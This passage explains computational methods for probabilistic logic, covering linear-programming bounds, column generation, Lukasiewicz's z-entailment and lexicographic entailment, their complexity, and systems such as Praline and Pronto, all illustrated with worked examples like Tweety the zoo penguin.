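Choosing by hand has an advantage when the designer knows what causes what, since maximum entropy gives peculiar answers if the premises describe causes naively. But a network needs more information than the premises usually contain. The network for penguins and legs requires five exact probabilities, including the proportion of other animals that have legs. The two premises supply one of these and a lower limit for another. Lukasiewicz saw an advantage in default entailment because it needs neither complete and precise probabilities nor a diagram without loops. Loops matter in the earlier example about cyclists, where the premises were that half of the students cycle and that 80% of the cyclists are students.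 A single arrow between "student" and "cyclist" can represent only one of these figures directly.

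## Computing the conclusions, and where the methods have been used

A Bayesian network uses independence assumptions to avoid listing every possible world. Logical entailment makes no such assumptions, so its linear program has one unknown weight for each world. With 20 propositions the program has about a million unknowns, and with 100 it has about 10³⁰. No computer could store the larger program, so practical methods have to find the tight interval without writing out the whole program.

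Sometimes a formula is enough to compute the conclusion. If the premises give only the probability of each of several events, the probability that at least one occurs is at least the largest of these and at most their sum (or 1, if the sum exceeds 1). Now suppose the premises also include the probabilities of pairs. For example, each of three products is in half of a shop's baskets, and each pair is in a quarter. The share of baskets with at least one of the products is then 0.75 plus the share with all three, which can be anything from 0 to 0.25, so the tight interval is [0.75, 1].

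Three products are easy to handle, but *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm is fast in every case. The result holds even if the premises are known to be consistent, as they are when all the figures come from the same data.

### Narrowing an interval step by step

The inference rules of Haddawy and Frisch do not need a linear program. To find the probability of Q, their procedure starts with the interval [0, 1]. Whenever the rules yield another interval for Q, it keeps only the part that the two intervals share. For example:

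- A has probability at least 0.9, and A⊃Q has a probability in [0.8, 0.95]. The probability of Q is therefore in [0.7, 0.95].
- B has probability at least 0.8, and B⊃Q has a probability in [0.8, 0.85]. The probability of Q is therefore in [0.6, 0.85].

Together these give [0.7, 0.85], which is the tight interval here. One can stop the procedure at any time, because the current interval always contains the tight one. If the intervals had no values in common, the premises would be inconsistent.

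Another of their rules covers implications with several conditions. If three conditions each have probability at least 0.9, and "if all three hold, then B" has probability at least 0.95, then B has probability at least 0.95 + 3 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.65. The steps also form a proof that a person can follow, but the rules may never reach the tight interval, as in the earlier example of "A and not A".

Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*, present Praline, a system that extends Datalog, a language of if-then rules. Praline combines rough bounds with exact optimisation. It first computes loose but correct bounds, then tightens them until each is within a chosen distance of the exact limit. They tested it on 30 programs, some with hundreds of thousands of facts. Praline treats facts as independent unless the user declares them correlated.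 This reduces the number of unknowns, but logical entailment does not assume independence.

One of their small examples shows how assuming too much independence can make a probability far too low. A patient with chest pain has had no tests. In the general population, 2% of people have a high level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, and 3% have an abnormal ECG. Among people with chest pain and high troponin, 90% have an abnormal ECG. One rule gives heart disease a probability of 0.85 if all three signs are present, so the patient's probability of heart disease is at least 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 1.5%. The full program gives a range of 1.5% to 2.1%. Treating the test results as independent would give 0.07%.

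### Using only the worlds that matter

The linear program may have 10³⁰ unknowns, but nearly all of them can be zero. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) states that if k premises are consistent, some interpretation satisfies them while giving positive weight to at most k + 1 worlds. For 50 premises, 51 worlds are enough, but finding them is difficult.

Column generation, a standard technique for very large linear programs, finds the worlds it needs one at a time. The solver starts with a few worlds and finds the best weights for them. It then searches for another world that would improve the answer, adds it and solves the program again. It repeats this until no such world exists, at which point the answer is exact.

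Hansen and colleagues give an example with three propositions. "A or B" has a probability in [0.3, 0.4], and "C and not A" has a probability in [0.25, 0.3]. The task is to find the lowest possible probability that A and B are both false. The solver has reached a solution with two worlds:

- B and C are true and A is false (weight 0.3).
- All three are false (weight 0.7).

The answer so far is 0.7. The search then finds the world where all three propositions are true. Moving weight to this world from the second world lowers the answer by the amount moved. The upper limit on "A or B" lets the solver move 0.1, so the answer falls to 0.6, and no other world can lower it further. The solver has used three of the eight worlds.

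Searching for a better world is itself NP-hard, but it involves only the truth values in a single world, and good software exists for such problems. A quick approximate search usually finds one. The solver needs an exact search only at the end, to prove that no better world exists.

Klinov and Parsia reported the largest of these column-generation tests in *Implementing an Efficient SAT Solver for a Probabilistic Description Logic* (2010). They checked the consistency of sets of 1,000 probability statements in 7 to 21 minutes on a desktop computer. In 1999, Hansen and colleagues reported solving problems with up to 500 unconditional sentences. In earlier experiments, 200 sentences, 20 of them conditional, had taken half an hour.

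Running time depends on more than the size of the problem. Finger and De Bona (2011), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied a phase transition in randomly generated problems. As the number of premises grows, the problems change quite suddenly from almost always consistent to almost always inconsistent, and the hardest ones tend to lie near the change.

The structure of the premises can also make the program smaller. Snow (1991), in *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision*, merges worlds whose differences do not affect the result. For example, in the rule "if A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ, then B", if A₁ is false, the rule is true regardless of the other propositions, so all worlds where A₁ is false can become one. The same applies to the worlds where A₂ is the first false condition, and so on. When all the conditions are true, two worlds remain, one where B is true and one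 where B is false. For ten conditions, this reduces 2,048 worlds to 12 without changing the tight interval. But no merging is possible for a sentence such as "an odd number of these propositions are true", because changing any one proposition's truth value changes the sentence's truth value.

Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) proved in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that a much smaller linear program can decide consistency when the connections among the propositions resemble a tree. For example, 100 propositions might form a chain in which the premises link only neighbours. The program then needs four weights for each neighbouring pair, one for each combination of truth values, and equations ensuring that two pairs that share a proposition give it the same probability. The 99 pairs need 396 weights in total, instead of about 10³⁰.

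### The two algorithms for default entailment

Lukasiewicz's 2001 algorithms for z-entailment and lexicographic entailment reduce these forms of default entailment to two problems that these methods already solve: testing whether a set of constraints is satisfiable and computing a tight logical interval.

The following theory shows how they differ. The only strict constraint is that all penguins are birds. The defaults are:

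1. Birds fly with a probability in [0.9, 0.95].
2. Birds are afraid of people with a probability in [0.7, 0.8].
3. Zoo animals are afraid of people with a probability in [0.1, 0.2].
4. Penguins fly with a probability in [0, 0.05].

Tweety is a penguin in a zoo. How likely is she to be afraid of people?

**Building the ordered partition.** For each default, the first algorithm adds the default's condition as a certainty and tests whether all the constraints can then hold together. Defaults 1 and 2 pass because Tweety could be a wild bird other than a penguin. Default 3 passes because she could be a zoo animal that is not a bird. Default 4 fails because it conflicts with default 1. The first three defaults get rank 0, and the algorithm repeats the test without them. Default 4 now passes and gets rank 1.

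**z-entailment.** The second algorithm starts with the strict constraint and the evidence that Tweety is a penguin in a zoo. These are satisfiable, so it adds rank 1, which causes no contradiction. Adding all of rank 0 would cause a contradiction, so it stops and leaves out all three defaults in that rank. None of the remaining statements involves fear, so the tight interval is [0, 1].

**Lexicographic entailment.** The third algorithm also starts at the highest rank, but it tests every subset of each rank and keeps the largest ones that are satisfiable together with what it has already kept. At rank 1, it keeps default 4. Rank 0 has eight subsets:

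- Any subset with default 1 fails, because default 4 already limits Tweety's probability of flying to 0.05.
- Defaults 2 and 3 fail together, because their intervals do not overlap.
- Default 2 alone and default 3 alone both pass.

The largest satisfiable subsets therefore contain one default each, and the algorithm keeps both subsets. Default 2 gives [0.7, 0.8] and default 3 gives [0.1, 0.2]. The algorithm merges these intervals by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit, so the answer is [0.1, 0.8].

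### Equal complexity, unequal running times

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether k premises are consistent is in NP, because the proof can be a list of k + 1 worlds and their weights. It is also NP-complete, which means a fast algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) calls this surprising, since it makes the problem no harder, in this sense, than deciding consistency in ordinary propositional logic.

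Lukasiewicz proved that deciding whether a default theory is consistent is NP-complete too. A short proof of consistency can give, for each default, its rank and a small interpretation that verifies the default and satisfies the strict constraints and all defaults of the same or higher rank.

Computing a tight interval requires numbers rather than a "yes" or "no", so the relevant class is FΔ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. For example, to find the lower end of the interval, it could check whether some satisfying interpretation gives ψ a probability of at most 0.5. If so, it could try 0.25, and if not, 0.75, halving the range each time. Lukasiewicz proved that computing the tight interval is FΔ₂ᵖ-complete for logical entailment, z-entailment and lexicographic entailment, meaning that it is among the hardest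 problems in the class. This remains true if every constraint has a single proposition as its conclusion and only a conjunction of propositions, or nothing, as its condition.

These classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, but they don't capture some differences that matter in practice. With the partition already built, the z-entailment algorithm needed three satisfiability tests for Tweety and the lexicographic algorithm needed eleven. For a rank with 20 defaults, z-entailment takes one test, while the lexicographic algorithm takes more than a million, or about 12 days at one second per test.

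A better way to search is to use the optimisation program that Hansen and colleagues describe, which finds the smallest set of sentences to delete from inconsistent premises. The lexicographic algorithm needs to do this within a rank. But if several consistent subsets tie for largest, the answer has to take all of them into account, and ten separate conflicts like the one about fear would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tied subsets.

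### Logic programs

Lukasiewicz designed the 2001 algorithms for probabilistic logic programs, whose rules contain variables, such as X in (fly(X)|bird(X))[0.9,0.95]. The algorithms first replace X with each name in turn. The zoo theory has five properties, so with 100 named animals it would have 500 propositions.

Probabilistic answer set programming also gives intervals, but here they arise because the rules can leave choices open. The basic facts are independent and have exact probabilities, so each world has an exact probability too. A world can have several answer sets, one for each way of settling the choices. *Probabilistic Answer Set Programming with Discrete and Continuous Random Variables* (2024) defines the lower probability of a statement as the total probability of the worlds where it is true in every answer set. The upper probability also counts the worlds where it is true in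 only some answer sets. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.3, and that rain means a match is either cancelled or moved indoors. The probability of a cancellation is then in [0, 0.3].

Researchers are still developing these systems. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2026) studies their complexity and how to implement them. One of its encodings adds the logarithms of the facts' probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and compares the total with a threshold.

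### Ontologies and their reasoners

An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a field, such as one that defines the types of cell in the body and how they are related. Many ontologies, including those written in the web standard OWL, are based on languages called description logics. *Probabilistic Description Logic Programs under Inheritance with Overriding for the Semantic Web* (Lukasiewicz, 2008) combines description logics with logic programs and Lukasiewicz's default theories, so that subclasses inherit both strict and probabilistic knowledge about a class unless an exception overrides it.

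Klinov and Parsia's program, Pronto, works with P-SROIQ, a description logic that includes conditional constraints. It uses column generation, but each world must also be consistent with the ontology. Pronto therefore generates a combination of classes and uses Pellet, an ordinary OWL reasoner, to check whether anything could belong to all of them. For example, suppose every A owns a dog, every B owns an animal that is not a dog, and everything that owns at least two animals is a D. Then nothing can be an A and a B but not a D. Pronto adds this as a constraint on its search, so it never generates that combination again.

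The tests used five existing ontologies, from fields such as neuroscience, earth science and fish anatomy, with randomly generated probability statements added.

| Probability statements | Average time in seconds, fastest to slowest ontology |
| --- | --- |
| 250 | 48 to 79 |
| 500 | 115 to 186 |
| 750 | 224 to 425 |
| 1,000 | 417 to 1,276 |

The largest problems involved 500 classes and so up to 2⁵⁰⁰ worlds, but Pronto generated fewer than 450 worlds on average. Klinov and Parsia attribute this mainly to the ontologies, which rule out most combinations of classes.

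These times are for a single consistency test, not for default entailment, which may need many such tests. The documentation for *Pronto* describes a separate check of whether lexicographic entailment can resolve all the conflicts in an ontology, but gives no running times.

Klinov and Parsia wrote in 2010 that, to their knowledge, nobody had used a combination of description logic and uncertainty in a real application, but they did mention experiments. In one, researchers translated the rules of CADIAG-2, a medical expert system from Vienna, into P-SROIQ and used Pronto to find the contradictions among them. CADIAG-2 has more than 18,000 rules that link one medical finding or disease to another, so the researchers had to test them in separate parts. They found many conflicting sets of rules. An ontology about breast cancer risk had been almost impossible to use with earlier versions of Pronto,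 which could barely handle 10 to 50 probability statements.

Testing consistency in P-SROIQ is far harder in the worst case than any problem in NP, because SROIQ is already that hard without probabilities. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) instead adds probabilities to EL++, a more limited language common in medical ontologies. Testing consistency is then only NP-complete. The paper again uses column generation and includes an example about dengue fever.

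The systems with published work from 2025 and 2026, Praline and probabilistic answer set programming, do not use Lukasiewicz's ranking of defaults. Pronto does, but its documentation is undated and lists no published releases, so it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it.
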